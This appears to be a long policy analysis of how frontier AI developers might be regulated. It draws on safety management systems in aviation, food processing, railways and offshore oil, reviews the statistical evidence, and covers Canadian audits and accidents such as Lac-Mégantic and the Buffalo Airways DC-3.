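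Aviation developed in roughly the reverse order, with detailed rules coming decades before safety management systems. US nuclear regulation also began with concrete rules and moved towards principles later. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge the nuclear precedent but think AI differs, because adequate safety measures do not yet exist for a regulator to prescribe and developers are best placed to invent them. They would favour more rules at the start if either assumption proved wrong.

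The most important assumption here is that regulators can judge a company's safety practices more easily than they can specify them. This is often true of expert work, as when a patient recognises a surgeon's bad explanation without knowing how to operate. But Schuett and colleagues also say that best practice for dangerous-capability tests does not yet exist, and a regulator that does not know what a good test looks like will struggle to judge one. It could still catch obvious failures, such as a company that ran no test or drew a conclusion that its results contradict. It would have much more trouble spotting a test that looked competent but was slightly too easy, which is probably the more common problem among well-staffed developers.

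### When it pays not to look

A company will search for hazards without being forced to only if it expects the results to be worth more than the search costs. It will then act on what it finds only if acting pays. Coglianese and Lazer write C for the cost of planning, M for what the company gains by carrying out the plan, and E(M) for its estimate of that gain before it starts. What the regulator has to enforce depends on both decisions:

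| Is the search worth its cost to the company? | Does acting on the results pay? | What the regulator must enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Yes: E(M) > C | Yes: M > 0 | Nothing |
| No: E(M) < C | Yes: M > 0 | The search |
| Yes: E(M) > C | No: M < 0 | Action on the results |
| No: E(M) < C | No: M < 0 | Both |

They think the last row is the most common. Enforcing only the action can also backfire, as a version of their own example shows. Suppose a company sees a 10 per cent chance that a safety review will reveal a change that saves it $1 million. The review is worth $100,000 to the company on average, so it will pay for one that costs less than that. Now add a 10 per cent chance that the review will reveal a hazard that the regulator will make it spend $2 million to fix:

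(0.1 × $1 million) − (0.1 × $2 million) = −$100,000

The company would now be better off without the review, even if the review were free.

A frontier developer faces a similar calculation when it decides how hard to test a model. If it finds a dangerous capability, it may have to delay the launch and pay for safeguards, even though much of the harm this prevents would have fallen on other people. Schuett and colleagues add that developers who expect the winner to take the whole market may sacrifice safety to be first. A law that requires safeguards only when the company's own tests find a danger therefore rewards weak tests. To correct this, the regulator also has to enforce the quality of the tests.

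Food regulators found this difficult. In 2000 and 2001 the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth and found significant violations in 44. Of those, 42 had an incomplete hazard analysis. The department had inspectors at every plant it regulated, but they lacked the expertise to judge a plant's plan and could check only whether staff followed it. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates seafood, visited fish processors once a year and examined one product line. About half the time that line was not running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. Canadian transport and offshore oil later provided larger tests of the same weakness.

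Even so, the Department of Agriculture found between 10 and 60 per cent less *Salmonella*, depending on the product, after it introduced the plans. Flawed plans may be much better than none. But this comparison does not control for other changes, including the new *Salmonella* limits the plants had to meet, so it cannot show what the plans would have achieved alone.

Private auditors could add expertise that the government lacks, but they have a reason to please the companies that pay them, and the regulator then has to judge the auditor as well as the company. Concealment is even harder to deal with, because a company's knowledge is most useful for finding hazards that outsiders would miss, and the company can most easily leave those same hazards out of its plan.

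### Unlisted dangers

A company could search honestly for its risks and still give a misleading picture of them. Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue this in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, which covers the frontier safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI, in a series that does not represent the institute's official position. They reviewed the early 2025 versions of the frameworks, some of which the companies have since revised.

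Collman and colleagues' main complaint is that the frameworks list particular dangers but do not estimate the total risk. Google DeepMind, for example, derived its capability thresholds from the main "foreseeable paths" to severe harm. A model might cause harm by a path nobody foresaw, yet a framework that covers every danger it lists can leave readers thinking the company has covered the important ones. Anthropic openly left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it did not understand them well enough. Collman and colleagues praise this openness but point out that a poorly understood danger is not necessarily a small one.

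They also object that several frameworks treat a test result as an upper bound on what the model can do. It is only a lower bound, because somebody else may get more out of the model after release.

As a remedy, Collman and colleagues want developers to publish estimates of the total risk they expect to impose, the reliability of their safeguards, and the rate at which their tests miss dangers, along with the level of risk they are prepared to accept. None of the five frameworks provided a process for producing such estimates. Collman and colleagues argue that even if the numbers are guesses, publishing them gives critics something to examine.

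Boeing greatly underestimated how often the 787's batteries would emit smoke, so putting a number on the risk did not make them safe. But because Boeing had given a number, two events were enough to show that it was wrong. An estimate of the risk of an AI-assisted pandemic would be harder to correct, since there would be no minor failures to check it against. Published estimates would help outsiders see what a developer was assuming, but they could not replace a standard.

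Collman and colleagues believe superintelligent AI would most likely lead to disaster, and say an honest estimate would show that developers should stop. Their criticism of the frameworks does not depend on that belief. Bronwyn Howell of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, starts from a similar premise but reaches a very different conclusion. According to HealthExec's *4 points crucial to the nimble regulation of GenAI*, she argues that risk management cannot prevent harms that nobody can forecast, accepts that some harm is inevitable while society learns, and prefers rules for specific uses. Society learned about seat belts from decades of car crashes, which did terrible harm but which it could survive. Howell's approach is reasonable if AI accidents stay within similar limits, but it is reckless if they might be worse than society can survive.

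### One release decision

Calder, an imaginary developer, plans to launch a new model in two weeks, and a competitor has just released a similar one. Calder's framework requires stronger safeguards if a model gives novices "substantial" help towards a biological weapon. To test this, the safety team asks two groups of novices to plan a harmless laboratory procedure that takes similar skills. The group with a search engine gets 30 per cent of the steps right, and the group with the model gets 42 per cent. Managers decide that a gap of 12 percentage points is not substantial and approve the launch without violating the framework.

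In aviation, underlying rules would set a minimum for a company in this position, define what counts as a hazard, supply an accepted test and give the regulator grounds to refuse.

Suppose only the minimum is missing. The authority has listed biological weapons as a hazard, approved the test and kept the power to block the launch. Everyone accepts the 12-point result, but nobody can say whether it is too high. If an official blocks the launch, Calder can reply that another official might have allowed it. Calder could also write its own minimum, but could later change it. In its original policy, for example, Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause training. Collman and colleagues found that a later version had dropped the promise.

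Now suppose the authority sets a limit of 10 points for biology but lets Calder decide which other hazards to consider. Calder has to add safeguards against biological misuse. During testing, however, staff notice that the model is unusually good at changing people's minds in long conversations. Calder did not list persuasion as a hazard, so nobody investigates further and the managers never discuss it.

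If there is a limit but no accepted test, Calder can repeat the study with different novices, give them less time and give the model fewer software tools. The gap falls to 8 points, and Calder reports that the model has passed. Calder might have a sincere reason for each change, but the limit does little good because the company that must meet it also controls the measurement.

If the regulator had no grounds to refuse a launch, Calder could miss the official limit on an approved test for a listed hazard and still launch. The law might require only that Calder publish the result and explain its decision. Publication might embarrass Calder, and customers or insurers might react, but the regulator could only ask it to reconsider.

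### What a regulator could supply first

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) treats standards, information for regulators and enforcement as separate building blocks. A government can therefore make progress on some before the others are ready.

Giving a regulator grounds to refuse a release takes legislation more than technical knowledge. A law could let the regulator block a release if the developer had withheld records, kept out independent testers or skipped a test that its own framework required. Officials could prove these breaches without knowing how dangerous the model was. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a proposal from the US advocacy group ARI, would go further by creating a defined procedure for restricting or pausing models that pose substantial risks to public safety. That wider power would be harder to use fairly without a minimum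 safety standard or an accepted test. Anderljung and colleagues warn that regulators who lack expertise are more likely to serve the industry they oversee.

A government could also define the main hazards fairly soon, as the United States did when it listed dangerous chemicals without telling every plant how to handle them. An official list of AI hazards would stop a developer from ignoring persuasion just because it was hard to measure. The developer would have to admit that it had no good test and explain why it wanted to release the model anyway. But a list can encourage companies to ignore hazards that aren't on it, so the law would need to keep a general duty to search for others.

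Setting a minimum is partly a political choice, because engineers cannot decide how much risk the public should bear. The government could state a tolerable risk of catastrophe now, but nobody could yet show that a model met it. Aviation regulators derived their limit for catastrophic failures from an accident record that AI does not have. A relative limit, such as Calder's 10 points above a search engine, is more practical. Like the limits on pilots' flying time, it would be crude, but it would give companies and inspectors the same figure to use.

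The accepted test is the hardest to supply because it depends on science that is still developing. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues wrote that no robust and comprehensive set of evaluation methods existed. A regulator could still specify how thoroughly a developer must test. US rules on chemical accidents similarly require written procedures for start-up, emergency shutdown and other stages but let the plant decide their content. An AI rule might set a minimum number of testing days, require that testers have the best available tools, and give an independent team the same access as the company's own staff. Such a rule would have prevented Calder from making its second study easier. It would not show that planning a harmless laboratory procedure is a good measure of the ability to make a weapon. If that measure is poor, using the 10-point limit could lead to approving a dangerous model or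 holding back a safe one.

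## What statistical studies show about safety management systems

Researchers have tried since at least the 1990s to determine whether organisations with a safety management system (SMS) have fewer accidents. They have found some benefit for ordinary workplace injuries, which happen often enough to analyse statistically, but they know much less about rare disasters. Nearly all their data also come from organisations that already had to follow other safety rules.

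### The 2012 review

By 2012 Australia required an SMS in aviation, shipping and rail. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), which investigates accidents, wanted to know what evidence supported this requirement. Thomas (2012) searched seven databases for the bureau's review, *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems*, and found 2,009 articles. Only 37 met his criteria, which included a numerical measure of safety.

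Of these, 23 were about workplace injuries and 14 were about rare catastrophic accidents, such as plane crashes or refinery explosions. No study covered railways, and only three covered aviation. The aviation studies examined errors by Australian maintenance workers, the relative importance of different parts of an SMS at airlines in Taiwan, and employees' attitudes to unsafe acts in the United Arab Emirates. None compared accident rates with and without an SMS.

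Most of the evidence was weak. The only randomised trial, at 15 US factories, got workers more involved in safety, but the researchers did not report whether injuries fell. Eighteen studies relied entirely on what people said about safety in their own organisation. An employee who likes the managers may rate both the SMS and the safety record highly, even if the SMS has no effect on safety.

The other 19 studies used objective measures, and 15 of these were about workplace injuries. Most found some benefit. Italian manufacturers with an SMS, for example, averaged 7.03 accidents a year, compared with 15.05 for those without. But this comparison cannot show whether the SMS made firms safer or whether safer firms were more likely to adopt one.

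Researchers also disagreed about which parts of an SMS matter. Accident investigation and control of subcontractors stood out in Thai construction, hazard tracking in US manufacturing, and giving workers more say in Spain. Thomas suggests that the overall effort may matter more than any single part. He also worries that the growing list of parts could spread a limited safety budget too thinly. A government that wanted a shorter list for AI developers would have little evidence on which parts to keep.

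Only four studies used objective measures of safety in industries where the main concern is rare disasters, and their results were mixed. In UK offshore oil and gas, accident rates were lower where managers were more committed to safety. But at hazardous sites in Europe, scores on a standard SMS audit did not predict injuries or leaks. A US study of several industries found only weak evidence that companies with fewer everyday injuries also had fewer disasters.

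The US result is a reason not to assume that a system that reduces common injuries also reduces the risk of catastrophes. A chemical plant that prevents falls can still have an explosion. Likewise, an AI developer could reduce the number of false or offensive answers its model gives without reducing the risk that the model helps someone build a weapon.

Thomas writes in his summary that an SMS "does appear to reduce accidents" in high-risk industries, but he concludes in his discussion that the research cannot adequately answer the question. Later writers have sometimes repeated only the more confident version. For example, *Implementation of safety management systems (SMS) in healthcare* (de Bell, Zhelev and colleagues, 2026) cites Thomas's review as concluding that SMSs improved safety in aviation, shipping and rail, although the review included no rail studies.

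Thomas also points out that nobody has run a randomised trial of parachutes, and that some safety measures are simply logical. To stop an accident from happening again, you need to find out what caused it. This is a good argument for investigating accidents, but a regulator can't use it to work out how much a full SMS helps, or whether companies will run one properly. *SMS Under the Microscope* (Darby, 2013) adds that an SMS might work partly because it makes everyone think about safety. If so, a different programme that got as much attention might work equally well.

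### Studies since 2012

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, studied US workplaces certified to OHSAS 18001, an international workplace safety management standard that requires certain processes but not a particular injury rate. They found that safer workplaces were more likely to get certified, and that injuries fell further after certification. This is better evidence than the Italian comparison because it separates the effect of the system from the kind of firm that adopts it.

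Other results are less encouraging. *A study of the effect of OHSAS 18001* covers 998 injuries at six Iranian companies, three of them certified. Safety improved after certification at only one of the three, and the injury rate was no lower overall in certified years. With so few companies, though, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

*Evaluation of effectiveness and improvement factors* compares safety effort scores at South Korean navy workplaces with and without a management system. In military engineering, the median scores were 72.8 with a system and 73.3 without. In ordnance, they were 80.0 with a system and 76.7 without. Neither difference was statistically significant. The scores measure effort, not accidents, but they suggest that a management system does not always change what people do.

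In a larger example, a Dutch national programme that ran from 2008 to 2012 required every public hospital to have a certified SMS, with the aim of halving harm to patients. Preventable harm fell by 45 per cent, but after researchers adjusted for changes in the mix of patients and for similarities within hospitals, the fall was 30 per cent and no longer statistically significant. The programme also gave hospitals guidelines on ten specific dangers, such as patient mix-ups. De Bell and colleagues note that the evaluation covered the whole programme, so nobody can tell how much of any improvement came from the SMS.

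The ATSB has since begun another study, *Safety study into the limitations in the application of safety management systems*, because several of its recent aviation investigations found significant problems with how operators used their SMSs. The study will document common deficiencies, which should help to explain how SMSs fail, but its stated purpose does not include measuring how many accidents they prevent. The ATSB had not produced a final report by June 2026.

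### How the FAA justified its rules

The FAA's *Safety Management Systems for Domestic, Flag, and Supplemental Operations Certificate Holders* (2015), which introduced the airline requirement, estimated benefits of $205.0 million to $472.3 million over ten years and costs of $224.3 million, so the costs would exceed the benefits at the low end of the range.

The cost estimate also left out the cost of fixing the hazards that airlines found, although most of the benefits depended on those fixes. If an airline used its SMS to find a fault and then modified its aircraft, the FAA would count the benefit of the avoided crash but not the cost of the modification. One company later told the agency that some of its fixes had cost hundreds of thousands of dollars per aircraft.

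Even so, an SMS does not have to prevent many accidents to be worth its cost. The FAA valued each life saved at $8.9 million, so saving about 25 lives over ten years would justify the $224.3 million cost. Preventing one crash of a full airliner would more than cover it. The same reasoning could justify requiring an SMS from AI developers, since a small reduction in the risk of a catastrophe may be worth a lot of paperwork, though the requirement could still leave most of that risk in place.

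To estimate the benefits, FAA staff read reports of past accidents and judged whether an SMS could have dealt with the causes. They identified 123 such airline accidents between 2001 and 2010, having initially counted 172. For the 2024 rule, they identified 35 accidents involving charter and commuter operators, four involving air tours and 11 related to aircraft design or production. The agency's method amounts to multiplying three numbers:

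benefit = cost of accidents × share an SMS could have affected × chance that it would have worked

The FAA had data on the cost of accidents and could estimate the share by reading the reports. But in 2024 it called the chance of success "uncertain" and gave no dollar figure for the rule's benefits, although it put the cost at $47.4 million a year. It described the evidence from companies that had adopted an SMS voluntarily as "anecdotal". When commenters asked for proof, it acknowledged a lack of studies showing lower accident rates.

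Reading old accident reports is a reasonable way to learn what kinds of problem an SMS might address. But it probably exaggerates how many accidents an SMS would prevent, because the reader already knows which hazard was important. Suppose a charter company has 200 hazard reports and enough staff to investigate 20 of them properly. After a crash, anyone can see which report the company should have investigated. But if the reports all looked equally serious beforehand, the company had a one in ten chance of investigating that one.

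The FAA also listed a 2020 helicopter crash in Calabasas, California, which killed nine people, among those an SMS might have prevented. But the operator already had an SMS, and US investigators had found that its failure to use and oversee the system properly contributed to the crash. The crash is therefore evidence that a good SMS might help, but also that having one is not enough.

Thomas cites a 2006 review of high-risk industries in which accidents had fallen less than expected after companies adopted SMSs. Most practitioners still believed that an "effective" system was the key to prevention, and concluded that companies had not adopted effective ones. They may have been right, but if every accident counts as proof that the SMS was ineffective, no accident record can count against SMSs. A fair test requires someone to judge which systems are effective before the accidents happen.

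### Why rare accidents are hard to study

If SMSs prevent a fifth of accidents, and a group of airlines without SMSs would average 20 accidents over a given period, then a group with SMSs that flew the same number of hours would average 16. But chance alone could easily give the first group anywhere from 11 to 29 accidents, so a researcher who saw 20 in one group and 16 in the other could not tell whether the SMSs had any effect.

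The researcher can work out how many accidents they would need by letting N be the expected number in the group without SMSs. The expected number in the group with SMSs is then 0.8N, so the expected difference is 0.2N. If accidents happen independently, the variance of each count, a measure of how much it varies by chance, equals its expected value. The variance of the difference is therefore N + 0.8N = 1.8N, and the standard deviation, or typical size of the random variation, is √(1.8N).

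By convention, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5 per cent of the time, which means a difference of at least 1.96 standard deviations. For an 80 per cent chance of reaching that level, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard deviations larger, or 2.8 in total:

0.2N = 2.8 × √(1.8N)

0.04N² = 7.84 × 1.8N

N ≈ 353

The researcher would need about 350 accidents in the comparison group and would expect about 280 in the group with SMSs. The number needed falls quickly as the effect gets larger. The table shows how long it would take to collect the data by comparing an industry before and after it adopted SMSs. It uses the FAA's count of 123 relevant airline accidents in ten years and the average of 43 accidents a year among US charter and commuter operators.

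| Reduction in accidents | Accidents needed before SMS | Airlines: years of data before and again after | Charter and commuter operators: years before and again after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,490 | 121 | 35 |
| 20% | 353 | 29 | 8 |
| 50% | 47 | 4 | 1 |

If SMSs halved accidents, researchers could probably detect it within a few years. A 20 per cent reduction would also be worthwhile, but confirming it for airlines would take decades. Charter and commuter operators have until May 2027 to adopt an SMS, so researchers might know how it affected their accident rate around 2035. By then, better equipment, different weather or changes in traffic could also have affected the rate. Airline accidents had already fallen substantially in the decade before the FAA required SMSs.

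Researchers could get more data by counting incidents and hazard reports instead of accidents, but those counts depend on people's willingness to report. Ioannou (2018) interviewed safety staff at five Mediterranean aviation organisations for *Factors affecting the collection of safety data* and found that fear of punishment and impractical reporting systems discouraged reports. A good SMS should encourage employees to report more, so the number of reported hazards could rise while the company gets safer.

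The problem is worse for frontier AI because there are only a handful of developers, and waiting for hundreds of catastrophes to test their frameworks would be unacceptable. Researchers could count smaller failures, such as successful attempts to get past a model's safeguards, but they would first have to show that these failures predict catastrophes.

### What an SMS adds to existing rules

US airlines with and without an SMS all had to fly approved aircraft with licensed pilots. Comparing their accident records, however carefully, can show what an SMS adds to those rules but not what it would achieve without them, which is the case that matters most for AI.

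For example, suppose an industry with no safety rules and no SMSs would have 100 accidents a year, rules alone would cut this to 10, and adding SMSs would cut it to 8.

| | Without SMSs | With SMSs |
|---|---|---|
| **Without underlying rules** | 100 | Unknown |
| **With underlying rules** | 10 | 8 |

Researchers who compare the two figures in the bottom row will correctly report that SMSs reduce accidents by 20 per cent. If SMSs achieved the same percentage reduction without the rules, there would be 80 accidents a year, ten times as many as with both SMSs and the rules.

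The percentage could also be different, because SMSs might do better or worse alone. Companies would have many obvious hazards left to find, but no standard for recognising a hazard or deciding whether a fix was good enough. If SMSs made companies overconfident, there could even be more than 100 accidents. Data from the bottom row cannot show which of these would happen.

The FAA's advice shows how much an airline SMS relies on other rules. When the agency consulted on its proposed airline rule in 2010 and 2011, several groups asked it to define an acceptable level of safety. The agency told airlines to measure their performance against the minimum requirements in existing regulations. Some tools for assessing an SMS use a similar baseline. *Assessing and Advancing Safety Management in Aviation* presents a five-level scale on which an airline whose maintenance programme only meets the regulations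 gets the lowest level for maintenance.

Studies from other industries have more events to count, because workplace injuries and medical errors are common, but they have the same limit. The US workplaces that adopted OHSAS 18001 were already subject to workplace safety law. Dutch hospitals employed licensed doctors and used approved medicines, and they received new clinical guidelines along with their SMSs. The study of UK offshore oil compared installations under the same national law, so it could not show what would happen under a different one.

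These studies are fair evidence that an SMS can make a regulated workplace somewhat safer, but they don't directly estimate the effect of an SMS by itself. A direct test would compare similar companies with and without SMSs, all subject to few technical rules. Canadian aviation came a little closer to those conditions when the regulator began to rely on companies' SMSs in place of some of its own inspections, although the aircraft still had to be certified.

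## What audits and inquiries found where management systems displaced inspection or detailed rules

No auditor has studied an industry that relied on safety management systems (SMSs) alone. The closest cases are four industries where a government required SMSs and cut back older inspections or rules, or relied on SMSs without checking that they worked. Three are Canadian industries regulated by Transport Canada. The fourth, British offshore oil, has the best record.

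| Industry | What the government cut back | What stayed in force |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian airlines, from 2005 | Direct inspection of whether companies followed the rules | Certified aircraft, licensed pilots, operating rules |
| Canadian business aircraft, from 2003 | The state's own oversight, which a trade association took over | Certified aircraft, licensed pilots, operating rules |
| Canadian railways, from 2001 | Little on paper, but the state rarely checked the new systems | Operating and track rules, with inspections |
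| British offshore oil, from the early 1990s | Many detailed technical rules, and a certificate for each platform | General legal duties, a specialist regulator, industry standards |

### Canadian airlines

Canada was the first country to require aviation companies to run an SMS. The rule took effect in May 2005 for airlines and the firms that maintain their aircraft, and the 74 companies already in business had until September 2008 to comply. Canada kept its technical rules, but Transport Canada changed how it checked that companies obeyed them.

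The Auditor General of Canada's *Oversight of Air Transportation Safety* (2008) gives the example of aircraft tyres. Inspectors used to check whether the tyres had enough air. Under the new approach, they would check whether the airline had a system for keeping its tyres inflated, and follow up if necessary. There is a good argument for this, because a working system covers every tyre, including the many that an inspector would never see. The department kept the right to inspect aircraft directly.

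Inspectors had to visit companies to review their new safety management systems, so the department moved staff out of traditional audits and inspections. Its policy was to audit certain airlines every 6 to 36 months, depending on risk and available staff. The Auditor General found that the department had not set a minimum level of inspections for the transition, measured how far inspections had fallen, or documented the risks of the change. Trainers told inspectors that the department was moving from technical specialists to systems auditors, and in 2007 the department had to clarify that it still needed specialists.

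Inspectors concluded that all 74 companies had the processes required for the second of four phases. At that stage they were checking that the processes existed. The department planned to wait until after the fourth phase to find out whether the processes worked.

A second audit followed in 2012, and the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts' *Chapter 5, Oversight of Civil Aviation* (2013) describes its results. Canada's rules met ICAO's minimum standards, but inspectors had carried out only 67 per cent of planned inspections and had prepared a plan beforehand in only about 35 per cent of the files the auditors reviewed. The Auditor General told a House of Commons hearing that the missed inspections mattered because the department was supposed to select only higher-risk companies and activities for inspection. National policy still called for a yearly inspection of every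 company. According to a passage of the audit quoted on openparliament.ca, a site that republishes parliamentary debates, about 70 per cent of companies were not inspected in 2010–11.

Transport Canada responded by replacing the yearly target with intervals of one to five years, depending on risk. Martin Eley, its head of civil aviation, told the committee that inspectors would still need to "go and kick the tires occasionally". Longer intervals for safer companies make sense if the regulator knows which companies are safer, but the auditors had found that the information for judging this was sometimes missing or out of date. The department also dropped companies' financial health from its risk ratings because its inspectors were generally not qualified to assess it.

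Transport Canada had fixed much of this by January 2016. Its internal *Follow-up Audit of Civil Aviation* (2016) found that the department had set a minimum level of surveillance and carried out its plans for 17 of 19 earlier recommendations.

Some of the lost inspections probably had more to do with money than with SMSs. In *Is TC spread too thin?* (Carr, 2014), Daniel Slunder, president of the pilot inspectors' union, said the union's membership had fallen by 20 per cent in ten years. He also said that a company audit used to take a week, and that assessing an SMS took at least twice as long. If he is right, the new approach saves inspectors' time only when they visit less often.

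Carr's union and another surveyed aviation inspectors in 2014, and 85 per cent thought that Transport Canada's approach to SMSs had exposed travellers to more risk. The unions had an interest in protecting jobs, and an opinion survey cannot measure risk. Stephen Nourse, who represented northern airlines, replied that inspectors had kept all their old tools and gained new ones. Carr answered that inspectors used the old tools less often.

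### An overloaded DC-3

On 19 August 2013 an engine caught fire on a Buffalo Airways DC-3 just after take-off from Yellowknife. The aircraft clipped trees and slid to a stop with its wheels up, but none of the 24 people on board was hurt. According to Vertical's *When Safety Management Systems Fail*, investigators estimated that the aircraft had been 1,235 pounds overweight, which made it harder to control. Regulations required the crew to calculate its weight and balance before departure, but they had not done so. Crews at the airline commonly filled in the weight and balance form during the flight, without accurate figures.

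For three years before the accident, Transport Canada inspected only the airline's SMS and never noticed the practice. An inspector who asked for the weight form before a few departures would probably have discovered the practice within a day.

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada (2015), the country's independent accident investigator, found that Buffalo Airways did not have an effective SMS. Transport Canada's three years of examining the SMS had therefore not been an effective check even on the SMS itself. The board criticised Transport Canada for concentrating on companies' SMS processes "almost to the exclusion of verifying compliance with the regulations". The board wanted a "balanced approach" that combined compliance inspections with audits of safety management (Werfelman, 2015).

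Carr describes a worse accident with a similar history. Transport Canada assessed the SMS of another airline, First Air, and found no problems. Twenty-two months later, one of the airline's Boeing 737s crashed in Nunavut, killing 12 people, and closer scrutiny then found several weaknesses, including an inadequate training programme. Some of these may have developed after the assessment, and investigators look harder after a crash, but an assessment that misses an inadequate training programme gives little assurance.

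The national accident figures are more encouraging. *New Push for SMS* (Werfelman, 2017) reports that accidents in Canadian commercial aviation fell from 128 in 2006 to 62 in 2016. That drop is much too large to be chance, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that Transport Canada's new approach made flying much more dangerous. But better equipment or changes in traffic could explain it as easily as SMSs could. About 60 per cent of the 242 deaths in those years involved air taxis, which did not have to run an SMS and often fly small aircraft into remote places.

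### Inspectors, judges and the safety board

The UCTE (2014), a union that represents Canadian transport inspectors, called the SMS an additional layer of safety that could never replace unannounced inspections. The union had an obvious interest in saying so, but a judge without that interest made a similar point. Virgil Moshansky, who investigated a 1989 airline crash that killed 24 people at Dryden, Ontario, had recommended safety management systems for Canadian aviation. In 2017 he told a parliamentary committee that an SMS "was never intended to replace direct operational oversight".

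The Transportation Safety Board agrees with much of this but still wants more companies to have an SMS. Its chair, Kathy Fox, told the same committee that the systems help any operator manage risk "when properly implemented". The board says inspection alone is not enough because inspectors cannot watch everything a company does, and a breach is likely to recur if they correct it without finding its cause.

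The crash of an Ornge air ambulance helicopter in May 2013 illustrates the second point. It flew into the ground at night near Moosonee, Ontario, killing both pilots and both paramedics. Ornge did not have to run a safety management system, and Transport Canada had inspected it often and in detail. Unlike in the Buffalo case, where inspectors failed to look for the breach, the inspectors found breaches and asked for plans to correct them, but Ornge lacked the capacity to carry those plans out. Because Ornge was cooperative, the inspectors thought that tougher measures were unavailable or inappropriate.

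In another case, Transport Canada considered an operator high-risk but postponed further surveillance while it waited for the operator's corrective plan. The operator repeatedly missed its deadlines, so it received less surveillance than planned even though it needed more.

Three of the board's recommendations after the Ornge crash dealt with SMSs and how Transport Canada oversees operators. *TSB Recommendation A16-12* (2016) asked Transport Canada to require an SMS from every commercial operator. About 90 per cent of certificate holders were not required to have one at the time, although the remaining companies carried passengers over about 95 per cent of the distance flown. *TSB Recommendation A16-13* (2016) asked the department to assess regularly whether operators' systems worked. *TSB Recommendation A16-14* (2016) asked it to match its surveillance and enforcement to each operator's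 ability to manage risk.

In March 2026 the board rated the response to all three "Satisfactory in Part". The department now expects to publish a first draft rule in 2027, which will extend the requirement only to certain design and manufacturing firms. The department has not shown that it regularly assesses whether SMSs work, or explained clearly how it will match surveillance to each operator's ability.

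By 2019 Transport Canada had made narrower inspections of particular processes its standard method, partly to verify compliance, and reserved full SMS assessments for cases where something had already gone wrong. The board welcomed the closer attention to compliance but objected that nobody was now routinely checking whether the systems as a whole worked. In 2021 the department acknowledged that its oversight of SMSs was weak. It had switched from one kind of check to the other in about ten years, probably because it lacked the resources to do enough of both.

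### Business jets and their trade association

Canada went further with private business aircraft: in 2003, Transport Canada delegated oversight of some operators' SMSs to the Canadian Business Aviation Association, which represented the operators, according to AVweb's *SMS Oversight Cited In Canadian Crash*. Unlike commercial airlines, business operators had no fixed dates for the stages of their SMS, and many still lacked a fully working system years later, as Wings' *Managing our safety risks* explains.

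One of these was Jetport, which had just acquired a new type of aircraft, the Bombardier Global 5000, and had not properly assessed the risks of introducing it. On 11 November 2007 the aircraft landed short of the runway at Fox Harbour, Nova Scotia, and ten people were injured. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Touchdown Short of Runway* recommended, among other things, that pilots learn to judge whether a runway's descent-guidance lights suit the aircraft they are flying. If Jetport had asked what was different about its new jet, it could have raised that question before the first landing.

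According to the official findings, which the Aviation Safety Network reproduces, nobody noticed the poor risk assessment because responsibility was divided among the regulator, the association and the operator. Transport Canada announced in March 2010 that it would take back certification and oversight. The transport minister, John Baird, called safety monitoring a core government responsibility that should not go to the private sector, according to AVweb's *Canada Boosts BizAv Oversight*.

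The state had taken oversight of business aviation back from the sector's trade association, but did not fully maintain it. Fox told a parliamentary committee in April 2017 that the department had briefed her board on plans to move inspectors from business aviation to higher-risk areas (openparliament.ca, 2017). She had not known that surveillance had stopped. The decision may have been reasonable, since business aviation has a very good safety record, but it left the sector with little planned oversight from anyone.

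The case is most useful as a warning about divided responsibility. Several people could have asked for Jetport's risk assessment, but each could assume that someone else had. One accident is not enough to conclude that industry oversight always fails, and the aircraft was still certified and the pilots still licensed.

### Seven hand brakes

Canadian railways have had to run an SMS since 2001. On 6 July 2013, a Montreal, Maine & Atlantic crude oil train that its engineer had parked on a slope for the night rolled about seven miles to the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic. It derailed there at 65 miles per hour and caught fire, and 47 people died.

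The engineer had set seven hand brakes. The national operating rule required crews to set a "sufficient" number and test them, without specifying how many. The railway's instructions required at least nine on a train of that length. The Transportation Safety Board calculated in its 2014 report on the disaster that the train needed at least 17, so the railway's minimum was also too low. Regulators later introduced a chart of minimum numbers.

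Of the Canadian cases, this one comes closest to a missing technical standard. The rule set an outcome but left the number of brakes to the company, which chose badly. A good SMS might have corrected the number, because it should have led the railway to test how many brakes a loaded oil train needed. The railway had written an SMS in 2002, but according to the 2014 report, Transport Canada did not audit it until 2010. The department kept inspecting the railway and finding the same problems, including poorly secured trains, but it did not make sure the company dealt with their causes.

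Four months after the disaster, the Auditor General of Canada published an audit of rail safety, which found that over three years Transport Canada had completed only 26 per cent of its planned SMS audits. The Auditor General's 2021 *Follow-up Audit on Rail Safety* found that the department had made real progress and was carrying out more inspections and more SMS audits. But it did not use the audit results to decide where to inspect, and it still had not assessed whether the railways' systems were effective, although several reports had recommended this over the previous 14 years.

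After 20 years of compulsory SMSs on Canadian railways, the government could not say whether they worked. The department had 149 full-time staff on rail safety for 75 railways, so lack of resources is only part of the explanation. Confirming that a railway has a procedure for assessing risks is also much easier than judging whether its assessments are any good.

### British oil platforms after Piper Alpha

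On 6 July 1988, gas condensate leaked and exploded on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea, killing 167 men. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded in 1990 that the night shift had most likely started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. The platform had a permit system to prevent this, but staff did not follow it properly. A government inspector had visited the platform weeks earlier, but Cullen thought the inspection too superficial to be much use.

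Piper Alpha had both detailed rules and government inspection. Cullen argued that such rules encouraged companies to aim for compliance, and that no general rulebook could anticipate how the hazards of a particular platform might combine. He recommended that most regulations set goals and leave the method to the operator. The government accepted all 106 recommendations and moved responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), a specialist safety regulator.

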